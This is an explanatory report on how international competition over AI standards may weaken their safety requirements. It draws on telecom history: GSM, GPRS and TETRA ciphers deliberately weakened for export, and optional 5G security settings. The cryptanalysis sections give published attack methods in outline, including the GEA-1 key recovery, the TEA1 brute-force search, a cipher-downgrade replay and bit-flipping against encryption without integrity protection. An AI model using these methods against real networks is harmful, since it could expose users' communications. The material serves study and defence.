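# What trade competition does to the safety requirements in AI standards

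## What a safety standard contains, and why countries compete to write it

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements for a product, a test or an organisation. Standards specify the shape of plugs, the purity of medicines and the radio signals that pass between a phone and a mast. Most are voluntary when they first appear. Even so, nontariff measures, most of them linked to standards, now affect nearly 90% of global trade, according to the World Bank's *Standards for Development*.

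Some standards exist to limit harm. Governments want such standards for artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States and China also want to write them, because they expect whoever does so to win markets. These aims can conflict. A requirement that protects people usually burdens the seller, so a government that promotes its exporters has a reason to oppose it, though it also has a reason to want their products trusted. Telecommunications and quality management went through this kind of competition decades earlier, and what happened to the safety requirements there is the main evidence for what may happen to them in AI.

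### Who writes standards, and how they become binding

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Roberts and Ziosi use this definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study for which they interviewed 50 AI standards experts. The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies, one for each country. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, does much of the world's AI standards work, according to *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a briefing by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The committee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets procedures for organisations that build or use AI. Dozens of other texts and projects cover topics such as terminology, incident reports and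 red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave).

Other bodies differ mainly in who may join. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose full members are governments. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write many of Europe's harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows a cited standard is presumed to have met the law. The European telecoms body ETSI admits companies directly, as does 3GPP, the partnership of seven regional telecoms bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks.

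ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, on points of substance, from any important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require unanimity. In ISO, a working group of experts drafts the text, the committee's members comment on it, and then the national bodies vote. A draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ETSI and 3GPP also seek consensus first, and if they can't reach it, they hold a vote that needs 71% approval. Anyone with enough support can therefore delay a whole document over one clause, and softening the clause is often the easiest way to end the delay. People who want a stricter clause can also delay the document, but company engineers usually do most of the drafting, and their employers will bear the cost of whatever they agree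 to.

A design can also become a standard without a vote. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) distinguishes *de jure* standards, which come out of a formal process, from *de facto* standards, which private companies establish by dominating a market. A country that sells enough of its AI systems abroad may therefore get its designs adopted as standards without winning support for them in a committee.

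A voluntary standard can gain force in several ways. Legislators may cite it, as the EU is doing with the CEN and CENELEC standards that will support its AI Act. In China, regulations have also shaped standards. Zhu describes a national standard on the security of generative AI whose drafters took its criteria from measures that seven state departments had already issued. A large buyer may refuse to deal with suppliers that lack certification, a written statement by an outside body that a firm or product meets the standard, and any contract can include the same requirement. World Trade Organization rules also encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* (2025) puts the cost of certification at up to $425,000 for a firm in a developing country.

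So far these forces have had only a weak effect on AI. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said adoption of international AI standards was low, though companies were beginning to use ISO/IEC 42001. There are no public data on who has adopted which standards.

### The four parts of a safety requirement

Safety content means the parts of a standard that limit harm, including harm from deliberate attack. Bicycle helmets illustrate its four components well because Europe and the United States regulate helmets differently.

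| Part | What it settles | European standard (EN 1078) | US federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Which harm the product must limit | Shock to the head in a fall | Shock to the head in a fall |
| Level | How much is acceptable | Peak deceleration of 250 g | Peak deceleration of 300 g |
| Test | How to measure it | Drop onto a flat anvil at 5.42 metres per second | Drop onto a flat anvil at 6.2 metres per second |
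| Consequence | What follows from failing | No presumption that the helmet meets EU law | No legal sale |

In both tests a technician straps the helmet to a metal head with an accelerometer inside, drops it, and records the highest deceleration in multiples of gravity (g). The levels alone don't show which requirement is stricter, because the American test hits the helmet harder. The American rule allows a peak 50 g higher, but its drop is equivalent to a fall of about two metres, compared with about one and a half in the European test. For a head of the same weight, the American impact carries about 31% more energy.

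An American maker cannot legally sell a helmet that fails the US standard, but a European maker can still sell one that fails EN 1078 by showing in some other, harder way that it satisfies the law on protective equipment.

Each part can weaken while the other three stay the same. A committee could keep the 250 g limit but lower the drop height. It could stop requiring laboratories to heat and chill the samples first, which would let through a foam that turns brittle in winter. A government could leave the document unchanged but let makers vouch for their own results. In all these cases the published limit would still be 250 g, and a minister could truthfully say that the requirement had not changed. A standard may also lack a part from the start. A management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 sets procedures for an organisation to follow but no minimum level of performance for its products.

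For AI, the later parts of the list are harder to write. NIST sorts possible AI standards by how ready the science is. Terminology and testing methods are among the topics it considers urgent and ready. It says test datasets and conformity assessment (the checking that ties a result to a consequence) need more scientific work first, and it considers interpretability, the study of why a model behaves as it does, less ready still. A committee could therefore agree today that a model must resist misuse, and describe in general terms how to test for it, well before it could agree on the test items or on the consequences for a developer whose model fails.

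### What the winner gains

Royalties are the most direct reward. If following a standard requires a patented invention, every manufacturer that follows it needs a licence from the patent's owner. Telecoms standards bodies ask owners to offer these licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, but the royalties can still be large. The licensing division of Qualcomm, an American chip designer, took in more than $5 billion in its 2024 financial year.

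A firm whose design becomes the standard also gets a head start, because it already has a working product when the standard is published, while its rivals still have to develop one from the text. Its compliance costs are lower too. If an international committee adopted the American helmet test, American makers would keep making the same helmets, but a European maker might have to thicken its foam, retool and pay for new laboratory reports.

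The fourth gain comes from customers who find it hard to leave. A telephone operator that has filled a country with one kind of equipment, or a ministry that has trained its staff on one kind of software, will put up with a lot before replacing it. Standards can also make leaving easier, since a common plug lets the customer change supplier. But the customer cannot easily change the plug itself, so the advantage lasts longest for whoever controls the standard or the parts around it that no standard covers.

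These motives are not equally strong in AI. Roberts and Ziosi found comparatively little demand for standards that make different companies' AI systems work together, because outside open-source models the systems seldom need to. Patent owners therefore have less to charge for. Protocols that let AI agents communicate may change this, though NIST notes that their developers sometimes work outside the formal bodies. Compliance costs and market access remain the main commercial motives in AI. This matters for safety because a firm trying to cut its compliance costs often targets the clauses that limit harm, whereas a patent owner earns the same royalty whether the required safety level is high or low.

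Governments also compete to write standards, for related reasons. Zhu argues that a country that leads in setting standards can gain a competitive edge, because other states may write its standards into law, and that it can also spread its values and technical preferences. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, apply this argument to the rivalry between China and the United States. They expect the spread of China's regulatory approach to lower barriers for Chinese exporters and raise costs and friction for American firms. They are arguing for American action, and they assert the size of the harm without measuring it. The World Bank (2025) gives the general claim some support. It finds that international standards bring large benefits to the wealthy nations and multinational companies that set them, and leave out many developing countries.

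### Two expectations about safety

One school of thought expects competition between countries to write standards to weaken the safety requirements in them. An exporter pays to meet a safety requirement in every unit it sells, while part of the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. A government that wants its exporters to win therefore has a reason to trim the requirement, and once one government does so, the others must follow or their own firms will lose sales. International committees then settle on what the least willing large participant will accept. Roberts and Ziosi support part of this argument by observing that industry writes compatibility standards with little prompting, whereas standards that limit harm to others usually need an outside incentive from regulators, reputation or commerce.

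The opposing school expects competition to maintain or raise safety requirements. Buyers pay more for products they trust, and one bad accident can ruin the market for every seller. Firms that already meet a strict requirement profit when their rivals must meet it too, so they have a commercial reason to support it. Large, strict markets can also raise requirements elsewhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after that state's rules on car exhaust. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules even where EU law does not apply. This effect requires a market too big to abandon and a product that is cheaper to make in one version than in two.

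Much of the disagreement depends on facts about the product. Safety helps to sell a product only if the buyer can recognise it. A parent can look for a certification label in a helmet, but a ministry choosing an AI model has no simple way to tell whether the model would help a stranger to build a weapon, and the stranger's victims have no part in the sale. How far a strict market's rules spread to other countries depends on how hard it is to make two versions of the product. A company can switch a content filter on in one country and off in another at almost no cost. Training a separate model for each market would be much more expensive, so properties that come from training should spread more readily than safeguards added afterwards. Powerful buyers could also make developers meet a standard by demanding certificates, as large retailers have done with their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt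 that this will work as well for AI, because so many sectors use the same models that no single buyer has much power over the developers.

On balance, these considerations slightly favour the first school for AI, but they are theoretical. The EU is a very large market, and it is attaching standards to a law. Both schools could also be right about the same document. A property named in its title may survive because removing it would look bad, while the test for that property gets easier.

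### The contest over AI standards in 2026

The US government's main office for testing AI models is also one of the government's main advocates in standards bodies. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest change probably follows from an executive order of 29 September 2026. The order instructs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*), so "SI" in American official documents since then means AI.

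NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the office several safety tasks. CAISSI is to develop guidelines on the security of AI systems, help industry write voluntary standards, and test models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is also to assess adversaries' systems, and has tested Chinese models as part of that work. The last task listed is commercial and diplomatic. CAISSI must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and, with NIST staff, "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". The same office must therefore find out what is dangerous about American models and resist foreign rules that might burden them. These aims conflict on paper, but that isn't evidence that anyone has yet weakened a test. CAISSI's draft guidance on measuring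 uplift, the extra ability that a model gives its user, is open to public comment until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

NIST also has a practical method for gaining influence. In its "Zero Drafts" project, it picks a topic, publishes an outline, takes comments from anyone, and writes a nearly complete text, which then goes to a formal standards body through the usual channels. The first two topics are documenting datasets and models, and testing AI systems. NIST presents the project as a way to speed up standards-writing and involve more people, and it may well do both. It also means delegates from other countries will start from American wording, and changing a draft takes more effort than leaving it alone.

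The second American instrument is the American AI Exports Program, established by the Trump administration's executive order *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). One declared purpose of the order is to ensure that "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide". Under the program, groups of companies offer a "full stack" of hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the government helps to sell it. The order also directs officials to analyse technical barriers to trade (product rules and tests that make importing harder) that hold back American products. A foreign safety requirement could count as such a barrier whatever its purpose.

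Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the programme's rollout as delayed and sometimes confused. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications by July. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia in mid-November. American diplomats will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the chosen companies get quicker export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. A second phase, for single deals without the full stack, opened to applications on 30 November under the programme's new name, the American SI Exports Program.

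The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets more exact entry conditions for nationality than for security. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. For security, applicants describe their measures and name the American cybersecurity standards they follow, or "comparable frameworks appropriate to the target market". Neither the required contents of a proposal nor the selection criteria include a level or a test for how the AI model behaves.

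The flexible wording on security is slightly looser than the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which referred to "deals that meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" (quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*). It could let a seller use a weaker local framework, but it could equally let a seller meet a stricter European one without doing the work twice.

How far any of this spreads American standards is unknown. When the call opened, a Commerce under secretary hoped for AI infrastructure "built on American technology, standards, and values" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals*, 2026). Winter-Levy and Tawil, in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), warned that the programme could approve deals that industry would have pursued anyway. If that happens, its effect on standards will be hard to distinguish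 from that of ordinary sales.

China's government has stated its ambition for longer. Zhu traces it to a 2018 white paper by a state standards institute, which treated AI as a chance to lead in a field where Western countries had not yet set the rules. Companies and research institutes do most of the drafting, while the state chooses directions and publishes the results. Beijing presents the effort as a public service. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, reported that President Xi Jinping called for collaboration without rivalries at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, while China and the United States were both training foreign students in their own approaches to AI.

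In November 2026 China's market regulator said the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Of these, 29 are foundational texts on subjects such as data governance, security and trustworthiness, and 49 deal with particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. The count is the regulator's own, and it doesn't show how many firms use the standards or how many of the 78 contain a level and a test.

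The word "safety" in a Chinese text also doesn't establish which property the text protects. The national standard on generative AI that Zhu describes lists violation of "core socialist values" as the first risk, ahead of discrimination and infringement of other people's rights. Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that China has so far treated model safety primarily as regime security.

Even so, the two countries' work overlaps. The Chinese regulator singled out a guideline on generative AI risks that it says China developed jointly with several other countries. NIST lists "Addressing risks in GenAI systems", very likely the same text, among the SC 42 projects it contributes to.

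## Encryption weakened so that radio equipment could be exported

Engineers can express the strength of encryption as a number, so encryption gives unusually exact evidence of how export markets affect a safety requirement. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, engineers wrote three European radio standards with weaker encryption than they could have provided: GSM for mobile phone calls, GPRS for mobile data, and TETRA for the radios of police forces and utilities. All three still listed protection against eavesdropping as a requirement, but some or all buyers got weaker protection.

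### Key length as a safety level

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of bits (zeros and ones) that only the sender and receiver should know. An eavesdropper who knows how the cipher works but lacks the key can try every possible key until the message makes sense. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. At *r* guesses a second, the search takes at most 2ⁿ/*r* seconds, and half that on average. For a 32-bit key and one million guesses a second, the maximum is about 4,300 seconds.

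| Key length | Possible keys | Longest search at 1 million guesses a second | Longest search at 83 million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 52 seconds |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 13 days | 3.7 hours |
| 54 bits | 18 quadrillion | 570 years | 7 years |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,300 years | 28 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585,000 years | 7,100 years |
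| 80 bits | 1.2 septillion | 38 billion years | 460 million years |

The last column uses the speed that *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reports for one graphics card attacking a TETRA cipher. Other ciphers take more or less time per guess, so the column is only a rough guide. Attackers can also split the work between machines, and a thousand such cards would try every 54-bit key in two and a half days.

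These times assume that the attacker has to try every key. If a flaw in the cipher lets the attacker skip most of them, the effective key length is shorter than the nominal length in the product's description. For example, a cipher with a 64-bit key gives only 40 bits of protection if the flaw leaves 2⁴⁰ possibilities to try, although it is still accurate to describe the key as 64 bits long. The level of safety depends on the effective length, which can only be found by studying the cipher itself.

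### GSM: 128 bits planned, 54 delivered

GSM, the second-generation mobile phone standard, went into service in 1991. Its first cipher, A5/1, dates from 1988–89 and encrypts the radio link between the phone and the base station. The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* reports that four engineers from the project told the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten they had originally wanted 128-bit encryption. They said negotiators from Britain, and possibly other countries, had fought it. Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor recalled a demand for 48 bits. The West Germans objected because they wanted protection from East German spying, and the key ended up with an effective length of 54 bits.

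Peter van der Arend, formerly of the Dutch operator KPN, gave the same figures in a 2014 interview, according to Crypto Museum's *GSM*. He said the pressure came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Under the compromise, he said, the key was nominally 64 bits long, but ten of those bits had no effect.

The engineers were recalling negotiations from about 25 years earlier. Their story is credible because they came from several countries and agree on the numbers, although van der Arend may have been one of Aftenposten's four, in which case his account is not separate confirmation. If they are right, the negotiators removed 74 bits and made an exhaustive search about 2 × 10²² times easier.

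A second, weaker cipher, A5/2, followed for buyers farther away. According to ETSI's *Report on the specification and evaluation of the GSM cipher algorithm A5/2* (1996), A5/1 was meant for the operators that had joined GSM by the late 1980s. As operators elsewhere adopted the system, sales began to conflict with national restrictions on exporting encryption, and the operators' association commissioned A5/2 to avoid that conflict.

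The association's 1993 policy based the level of protection on the buyer's country. Members of CEPT, the European conference of postal and telecommunications administrations, could use A5/1. So could full members of COCOM, the Western committee that controlled strategic exports during the Cold War. COCOM barred most embargoed countries from buying GSM and let a few buy it with encryption irreversibly disabled. All other countries would get A5/2.

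ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) designed A5/2. The cipher had to make a call no easier to tap over the radio than on an ordinary telephone line and satisfy the export controls of several European countries. SAGE delivered it in March 1993, two months early, because the need had become more urgent. Its evaluators reported finding no basis for a practical eavesdropping attack. Thirty years later, Meijer and colleagues cited A5/1 and A5/2 as warnings of how secrecy lets exploitable ciphers stay in use for decades.

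### GPRS: how 64 bits became 40

GPRS added data services to GSM and gave many people their first mobile internet connection. SAGE designed the GPRS cipher, GEA-1, in 1998. ETSI's *Report on the specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption* (1998) lists the requirements, which included minimal export restrictions "because of the global use of GSM". SAGE turned this into a design criterion that the algorithm "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". The next criterion was that its strength "should be optimized taking into account the above requirement", so the designers could make GEA-1 only as strong as export rules allowed.

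GEA-1 also had to offer protection at least comparable to that of GSM's existing ciphers, but it fell 14 bits short of A5/1's 54, a factor of about 16,000. Outsiders could not easily check this because ETSI kept the specification secret from all but approved recipients. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues eventually obtained it from an anonymous source and published the first public attack on GEA-1 in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2021).

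GEA-1 first mixes the 64-bit key with some public information, such as a frame counter, to make a 64-bit seed, which it uses to fill three shift registers, A, B and C. These hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. A shift register is a row of bits that moves along one place at each step, while the bit that drops off the end flips some of the others. All three registers read the same seed, but B starts 16 places along it and C starts 32. The cipher then combines the registers' outputs into a keystream, a sequence of bits that it adds to the message to encrypt it.

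Registers A and C can start in only 2⁴⁰ joint states, although they hold 64 bits between them and should be able to start in nearly 2⁶⁴. Each joint state is produced by 2²⁴ different seeds. (In linear algebra, the kernels of the two filling operations share a subspace of dimension 24.) The 2⁶⁴ possible seeds therefore produce only 2⁶⁴ ÷ 2²⁴ = 2⁴⁰ joint states.

An attacker can deal with register B separately, so it doesn't make up for the loss. The attacker computes B's output for each of its 2³² states once and stores the results in a 44.5-gibibyte table. For each of the 2⁴⁰ states of A and C, the attacker calculates what B must have produced to give the intercepted keystream and looks for it in the table. A match reveals the seed, and the attacker then recovers the key by running the set-up backwards. The attack needs 65 known bits of keystream, which predictable packet headers can supply.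 Beierle and colleagues ran it on four 64-core processors in an average of 25 minutes.

They also tested whether the flaw could be an accident. They generated a million random designs for each pair of registers, keeping the register lengths and changing the pattern of bits that flip. For A and C, 998,027 of the designs lost fewer than five bits, and the worst lost nine. The worst design for any pair lost 11 bits, whereas GEA-1 loses 24. CASA (2021), a cybersecurity research cluster in Bochum, Germany, which includes some of the team, compared the odds of the flaw arising by chance to those of getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row. The experiment is strong evidence that somebody chose the weakness, though it doesn't show who asked for it.

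### TETRA: how 80 bits became 32

TETRA, which ETSI standardised in 1995, is the most widely used police radio system outside the United States. It originally had four secret ciphers. TEA2 was for police and emergency services in Europe, and TEA3 was for those elsewhere. TEA1 and the little-used TEA4 were for general commercial use. Operators of pipelines, railways and electricity grids came to use TEA1, as did some police and military users outside Europe.

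All four ciphers take an 80-bit (ten-byte) key. TEA2 and TEA3 hold it in a ten-byte register, but TEA1's register holds only four bytes. TEA1 reads the key one byte at a time. It combines each byte with the first and last bytes in the register, looks up the result in a fixed table, and pushes the value it finds into the register. From the fifth byte onwards, each new byte pushes an old one out. After ten steps only 32 bits remain, and the keystream depends only on those bits and a public counter. About 2⁴⁸ different keys produce each 32-bit value, and all of them decrypt the same traffic.

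Meijer and colleagues extracted the ciphers from a Motorola radio. Trying every 32-bit value took them 52 seconds on one graphics card. An attacker only has to listen, and can then read live or recorded traffic and encrypt forged messages. A second search of seven minutes recovered the full 80-bit key, which works across a whole network instead of on a single channel.

ETSI's *TETRA Air Interface Security, Algorithms Specifications* (2025) now confirms the reduction. It gives the key length as 80 bits, but its loading instructions refer to "the reduced CK [cipher key], i.e. the 32 bits" that remain in the register.

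### Sales, export law and interception

Three factors could explain these reductions: the wish to sell abroad, the export-control laws that restricted such sales, and intelligence services' wish to listen in.

The evidence suggests that A5/1 was weakened to make interception easier. Export sales are an unlikely reason, since the cipher was meant for GSM's original members. Thomas Haug, one of GSM's main architects, said a British delegate told him that the British secret services wanted easier eavesdropping. His account is second-hand, but it fits what the other engineers remember about the negotiations.

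There is better evidence for A5/2, GEA-1 and TEA1 that sales and export law together led to weaker encryption. Suppliers wanted foreign customers, and the law kept strong encryption from many of them. ETSI's reports on A5/2 and GEA-1 give both reasons. Before releasing each cipher, SAGE's members consulted their national authorities, and six authorities approved.

The next GPRS cipher, GEA-2, also suggests that export law had kept the encryption weak. It appeared about a year after GEA-1, and Charles Brookson, whom Beierle and colleagues quote, wrote in 2001 that "the easing of export control legislation" had allowed the improvement. GEA-2 is not strong by current standards, since Beierle and colleagues broke it with work equivalent to about 2⁴⁵ trials. But their attack needs 1,600 bytes of known keystream, and they found no sign of a deliberate flaw like GEA-1's.

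The 40-bit figure may have come from a French decree of 1998, which exempted ciphers from authorisation if an attacker could try all the keys in 2⁴⁰ attempts. Beierle and colleagues point out the match with GEA-1, but it is imperfect because the exemption covered use and import, not supply or export. A separate clause exempted ordinary mobile phones even for export, but not the base stations they connect to.

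Interception was probably one purpose of the export laws too. A survey of cryptography law by Bert-Jaap Koops, which Beierle and colleagues quote, found that French civilian cryptography "had to be breakable" even in state-owned industry. Some members of SAGE also worked for governments when the group designed the TETRA ciphers. None of this proves that an intelligence service specified the flaws in GEA-1 or TEA1.

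In these cases, competition for foreign sales mattered because it made selling a radio with a weak cipher more attractive than losing the sale. This differs from the common argument that exporters trim safety requirements to save money. Motorola offered firmware with TEA1, TEA2 or TEA3 for the same series of radios, so stronger encryption did not require a more expensive radio, and manufacturers might well have preferred to advertise the stronger encryption.

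### ETSI's defence of TEA1

Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible for TETRA, answered the criticism in a 2023 interview with the journalist Kim Zetter, *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*. He declined to call the reduction a backdoor. If TEA1 had 80 bits of entropy (effective key length), he said, "it wouldn't be exportable". He added that ETSI would have preferred the strongest possible key, that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, and that customers were responsible for judging their own needs. An ETSI spokeswoman said the vendors knew about the reduction and could have advised their customers.

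Murgatroyd's point about exports is credible. He knew of Western European companies that had failed to get permission to supply TEA3 to foreign customers and had to sell them TEA1 instead. Cees Jansen, who helped develop the ciphers at the Dutch firm Philips Crypto, independently said that TEA1 needed the reduction to get export approval, according to Crypto Museum's *TEA1*. Jansen added that the reduction was clearly visible in the specification, but only approved recipients could read the document.

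Export law does not explain why TEA1 appeared to have an 80-bit key. Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* that a key openly described as 32-bit would have met the same rules. ETSI might have given all four ciphers the same key format so that they could share a system for distributing keys. But it could have kept that format and still disclosed the effective length. When Zetter asked why it had not, Murgatroyd replied that the algorithms were private and available only under a non-disclosure agreement.

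His claim that 32 bits was once enough is doubtful, and he qualified it with "I can only assume". ETSI's speed measurements for GEA-1 allow a rough check. In 1998 a simple program on a 300 MHz Pentium II generated about 297,000 bytes of GEA-1 keystream a second in 50-byte blocks, or nearly 6,000 blocks a second. If testing a TEA1 key took about as long as generating one block, a single office computer could have tried every key in just over eight days, and a hundred computers could have done it in two hours. A 32-bit key would have stopped a hobbyist, but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. The French exemption for weak ciphers also went up to 40 bits, which allows 256 times as many keys as TEA1 had.

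Radio networks also last a long time. Murgatroyd said computing power had doubled every 18 months. At that rate, after ten years the single computer's search would have taken two hours instead of eight days. ETSI had required GEA-1 to last at least ten years, so its experts were used to planning that far ahead.

The argument that customers should judge for themselves is the weakest part of the defence. Murgatroyd agreed that this was difficult with a private algorithm. He also accepted Zetter's point that a utility buying TEA1 radios would not even hear about the stronger ciphers it wasn't allowed to buy. Even the ETSI project group that ordered the ciphers did not know about the reduction until SAGE delivered them.

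### Why the weaknesses lasted

Secrecy removed the commercial penalty for a weak product. Customers saw an 80-bit key and did not know that TEA1 gave only 32 bits of security. If they had known, some would have added their own encryption or demanded a lower price, and rival radio systems could have advertised their greater strength. Competition is usually expected to protect safety because buyers pay more for products they trust, but this cannot happen when buyers trust a weak product as much as a strong one.

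The non-disclosure agreements mainly kept the TETRA specifications from academic researchers and customers. They were much less of an obstacle to serious attackers. Manufacturers in many countries had the specifications, so Meijer and colleagues think it likely that hostile states had them too.

Only insiders reviewed the ciphers' security before release. For A5/2, SAGE divided its seven member organisations into a design team of two and an evaluation team of five. For GEA-1, it divided six organisations in a similar way. Four manufacturers also looked at GEA-1 in advance, but SAGE gave them a modified version that matched the real one only in complexity and performance, so they could not check the real cipher's security. SAGE kept its full evaluation reports on both ciphers to itself.

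According to the summaries ETSI published, GEA-1 passed all its statistical tests, at least 11 of them, and gave "an adequate level of security" in its operational context. But these tests check whether the keystream looks random, and a keystream can look random whether it comes from 2⁴⁰ starting states or 2⁶⁴. The evaluators also analysed the cipher mathematically, and either missed the loss of 24 bits or considered 40 bits adequate. The published summary doesn't show which.

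The weak ciphers stayed in use on old equipment after outsiders had exposed them. In 2011 the researchers Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette reverse-engineered much of GEA-1 and demonstrated an attack on stage in under 15 minutes. ETSI banned the cipher from new phones in 2013. Beierle and colleagues later tested a range of phones and found that all of them still supported GEA-1. The six they listed came out between 2016 and 2018 and included the iPhone 8, the iPhone XR and the Samsung Galaxy S9. Their radio chips came from five manufacturers.

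The ban had little effect because phones that included GEA-1 could still pass certification. The Global Certification Forum, which runs the industry's certification scheme for phones, added two tests for the cipher's absence only in January 2021, after the researchers had reported the problem. By then, the standard had prohibited the cipher for more than seven years.

A weak cipher can do damage even when nobody chooses to use it. In a survey of 100 operators that Beierle and colleagues cite, none preferred GEA-1, while 58 preferred the stronger GEA-3 and 38 preferred no encryption. But if an operator relies on GSM's authentication, an attacker can record a session encrypted with GEA-3, later set up a fake base station, replay the old authentication request and order the phone to use GEA-1. The phone then encrypts new data with the old session key, which the attacker can recover by breaking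 GEA-1 and use to decrypt the recorded session. CASA judged that the remaining danger to phone users was small, because most traffic had moved to 4G and apps now add their own encryption.

TETRA networks are harder to fix because changing the cipher means updating or replacing every radio, and the old and new ciphers can't run securely side by side in the meantime. Meijer and colleagues expect this to be infeasible for many networks. They suggested adding end-to-end encryption, which protects a message from sender to recipient, but in 2025 their firm found a deliberate weakness in that encryption too. One option cuts a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*. Schneier (2025) wrote in *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* that it was unclear who used this version or whether they knew about the flaw.

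ETSI has since changed its position on secrecy. In 2002, 3GPP agreed that the specifications of A5/3 and GEA-3, the successor ciphers for GSM and GPRS, should be public. ETSI kept the TETRA ciphers secret for another two decades, including three new ones it introduced in 2022, because, according to Murgatroyd, governments strongly recommended it. In November 2023, three months after Meijer and colleagues published their findings, ETSI (2023) announced that it would release all the TETRA algorithms and welcome independent academic review.

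Alich and colleagues soon used the access to publish the first detailed public study of TEA3. They found that its 80-bit key register splits into two 40-bit parts, a surprising flaw, but they could not turn it into a practical attack. Their failure to do so gives TEA3's users some reassurance from researchers with no stake in the product.

Publication has not ended the sale of weaker encryption to some customers. TEA7, the 2022 replacement for TEA1 and TEA4, takes a 192-bit key and reduces it to an effective 56 bits. At the speed of the graphics card that broke TEA1, trying all 2⁵⁶ keys would take about 28 years, or roughly a day with ten thousand cards. ETSI now states the effective length publicly, so a railway or power company can check it before buying radios.

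## Security features in 5G that operators may leave switched off

Fifth-generation mobile networks (5G) have far stronger ciphers than the radios of the 1990s, and their specifications are public. The weak point is now the settings, because 3GPP requires phones and base stations to support several protections that operators may leave off. A network can therefore comply with the standard and still send its customers' data unprotected.

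### "Mandatory to support" and "optional to use"

A feature that is mandatory to support must be present in the product for a phone maker to claim compliance, while one that is mandatory to use must also be running in the network. *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes which 5G protections are in each category. Phones and networks must support and use integrity protection, which detects altered messages, for signalling (the messages that manage the connection). They must support encryption of signalling, and both encryption and integrity protection of user data, but operators decide whether to use them. Equipment must also support "null" algorithms, which leave messages unchanged.

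Requiring companies to support a security feature but not to use it helps a committee agree, because support and use fall to different companies. Chip designers and equipment makers pay to build the feature, while operators who switch it on pay for extra processing and new SIM cards and face complaints from customers whose old phones stop working. Under this compromise, manufacturers know what to build and operators get a feature they may want later. Neither side has to decide whether customers will be protected. A laboratory can confirm that a phone has the feature, but not that the network will keep using it, because the operator can change the settings at any time.

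*5GMap* (Paci, Chiacchia and Bianchi, 2024) quotes an example that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found in the 5G security specification. One clause says that a base station "shall support" encryption and integrity protection for user data on an internal link, but a note to the clause allows operators to turn either one off.

There are good reasons to make some of these features optional. A phone must be able to make an emergency call on a network that cannot identify it. A company may already protect its own traffic. A traveller may reach a country whose networks have only older equipment. Some countries also forbid encryption in certain cases.

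### Detecting altered data

Encryption hides a message but does not stop an attacker from changing it. 5G ciphers add a secret keystream to the message bit by bit, so flipping a bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. If a phone sends a packet to address *p* and encrypts the address with keystream *k*, it transmits *p* ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ means adding bits without carrying. An attacker who can guess *p* and wants to replace it with another address, *p′*, adds *p* ⊕ *p′* to the signal, which turns it into *p′* ⊕ *k*. The network decrypts this as *p′*, so the attacker has changed the address without learning the key.

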